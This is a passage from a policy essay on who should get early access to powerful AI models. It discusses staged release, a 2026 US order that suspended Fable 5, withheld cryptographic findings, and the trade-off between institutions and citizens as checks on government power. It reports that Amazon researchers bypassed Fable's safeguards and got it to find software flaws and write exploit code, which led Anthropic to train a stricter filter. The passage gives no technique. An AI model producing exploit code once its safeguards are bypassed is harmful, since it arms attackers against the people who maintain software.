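Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix thousands of flaws, so it is good evidence that staged release can work for computer security. It is much weaker evidence about checking power, because Anthropic chose partners for the software they maintained, and a newspaper or an opposition party would rarely qualify. The company seems to have chosen sensibly, but no law specified whom it had to include, and an organisation it rejected had no obvious way to appeal.

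### Nineteen days without Fable

Access to Fable 5 lasted three days before the American government intervened. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control rules to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

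Officials did not explain their security concern in detail in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

When Anthropic repeated the tests, older and weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. All of this comes from Anthropic's own report, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small.

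On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and significant compute for government testing and research.

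The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of its AI. They also report that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

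There is no good evidence that the Fable order was retaliation. But a government that can stop a model without publishing its reasons could use the same power against a company it disliked, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers could volunteer to give the federal government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, would decide which models qualified. The part of the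 order on releasing models gives no role to Congress or the courts.

A 30-day lead is small on METR's trend, where it corresponds to handling tasks about a fifth longer. But a month is a long time to know about software flaws that nobody else can find. The order also rules out reading its section on model releases as authority for compulsory licensing, but the administration used its separate export-control powers to stop Fable.

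### Findings that the public cannot read

The third case concerned knowledge rather than a model. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

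The public first learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had found problems affecting some systems in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

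VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the secret had lasted for months. He writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, that it is unclear whether all of them did, and that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Wheatley (2026) adds in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency is considering tighter restrictions.

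Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks that did not affect any system in use. In November it showed its work on another kind of encryption to an independent group of cryptographers before publishing it.

There is a strong case for withholding a method that could expose people's bank details until banks can replace their software, but keeping it from every independent reviewer is harder to justify. A small panel of judges, legislators and outside cryptographers could check whether the danger was real and whether the NSA was putting defence ahead of spying, without learning every detail of the attack. The companies did not mention such a panel in their statement.

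| Case | Who decided | Who got access | How long | When the public followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Nine weeks before a public version | 9 June, with strong safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The American government barred foreigners; Anthropic suspended everyone | From 26 June, some American organisations, for Mythos 5 only | Nineteen days for Fable's users | 1 July, with a stricter filter |
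| Cryptographic findings | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the government | The government and restricted groups at the companies | Months, with no announced end | Told in December that weaknesses exist, but not how to exploit them |

### Less dangerous, but easier to capture

Equipping institutions is much less risky than equipping everyone. At the one-in-ten-million risk per person used in the earlier example, giving a dangerous capability to 20,000 legislators, judges, auditors and staff would create a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, compared with 63 per cent for ten million people. The institutions could also use the AI on guarded servers that log every request, so that a spy in a senator's office couldn't copy the model.

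But a government that wants to escape these checks needs to control only a few institutions. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20 per cent chance of coming under the president's control. If those chances were independent, the chance of the president controlling all five would be about 1 in 3,000. But they may be linked, because one party may win the presidency and the legislature, then appoint the judges and the auditor. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, the chance of the president controlling all five is at least 10 per cent.

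How many institutions must stay independent depends on what they need to do. One honest auditor or newspaper may be enough to expose an abuse, but stopping it requires a body with the legal power to give orders, such as a court. A president who has captured the courts may ignore what newspapers report. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some would be hard for one person to remove alone.

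Whoever grants access to AI also gains influence over those who rely on it. A legislator whose AI comes from a company may hesitate to investigate that company, and a newspaper that needs the government's approval to keep its model may drop a story. Buying from several suppliers helps the legislator, but it doesn't help the newspaper if the government approves all of them. Parliament could reduce both problems by listing in law who is entitled to access, so that the opposition got each model on the same day as the president without having to ask.

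Even if these institutions did their job faithfully, Anna would have little to bargain with. In the earlier bargaining model, a court that stopped the ruler from using robots unlawfully would help Anna by making the ruler's outside option worse, but her own would still be close to zero. She would also have to hope that judges and legislators kept caring about people whose work nobody needed.

Dean Ball, who works on the future of free societies at OpenAI, takes this worry seriously in a personal post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He argues that people can lose power even while they still vote, and that written rights alone won't protect them. But he also fears a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions, so he doesn't conclude that power should be dispersed as widely as possible. He compares the American constitution to a solar system, where bodies of different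 sizes hold one another in place. His balance would include both strong institutions and individuals with broad access to AI and control over it.

*All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, puts more weight on the danger of restricting access. It argues that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it in the McCarthy period or under the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, even though the Soviet spies and the terrorists were real. These cases are a good reason to make today's restrictions expire unless somebody can justify renewing them, though they don't show that the restrictions are mistaken.

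### Institutions compared with citizens

| | Institutions with the strongest AI | Citizens with their own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of access | The same day as the executive, if the law requires it | About four to eight months later, for open weights |
| Speed of response | Hours for a determined legislature, often years for a court | Minutes, once enough people have agreed to act |
| Revocability | A supplier or government can cut it off | Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but police can take the machine |
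| Resistance to capture | A few appointments may be enough | Millions of owners are hard to control, unless most run the same compromised model |
| Legal power | They can demand records and give orders | They can complain, sue, vote and withhold what they own |

Being able to revoke access to a model is useful when a criminal has it, but it is a serious weakness when a court is investigating the person who can revoke its access. The Fable episode shows how this could happen. If a legislature had relied on Fable to investigate the president that June, it would have lost the model on a Friday evening and waited nearly three weeks to get it back, whereas Ben's open-weight model would have kept working.

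A court or legislature could therefore keep a copy of a strong model on machines it controls, with its own power supply and technicians. The copy would be harder to guard than one on the developer's servers, and a theft could put the weights in anyone's hands. An older model would be safer to keep this way. The institution could use the newest systems in ordinary times and fall back on its own copy if someone cut off its access to them.

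### Doing both

Each approach can make up for the other's weaknesses. Under a staged release with fixed dates, software defenders and the institutions that check power might get a new model first, other organisations after two months, and the public after six. The developer or government could extend a stage only by persuading an independent panel that the danger remained. The public might never get access to the most dangerous biological abilities. Neither Anthropic's partners nor the public had such a timetable.

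A timetable would also give citizens a clear warning. It is hard to tell when a slow seizure of power has gone too far, but anyone can see when a government misses a date for releasing a model or publishing its AI logs.

Citizens' older models could then do much of the searching. If agencies published logs with private details removed, Ben's agent and thousands of others could look for suspicious patterns, and an auditor with full access could investigate the best leads. Checking a claim often takes less ability than making it. For example, Anthropic used weaker models to test whether Fable had revealed anything new, and outsiders could have run the same test if they had been allowed to read Amazon's report.

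The public would also need some power over the auditor. A law could require the auditor to investigate any complaint with 100,000 verified signatures, so that the president's allies couldn't quietly ignore it. The institutions might also lease part of their compute from citizens like Anna, in data centres that several independent bodies oversee. This leasing would be a small part of the economy, but the people protecting Anna's rights would then need something from her.
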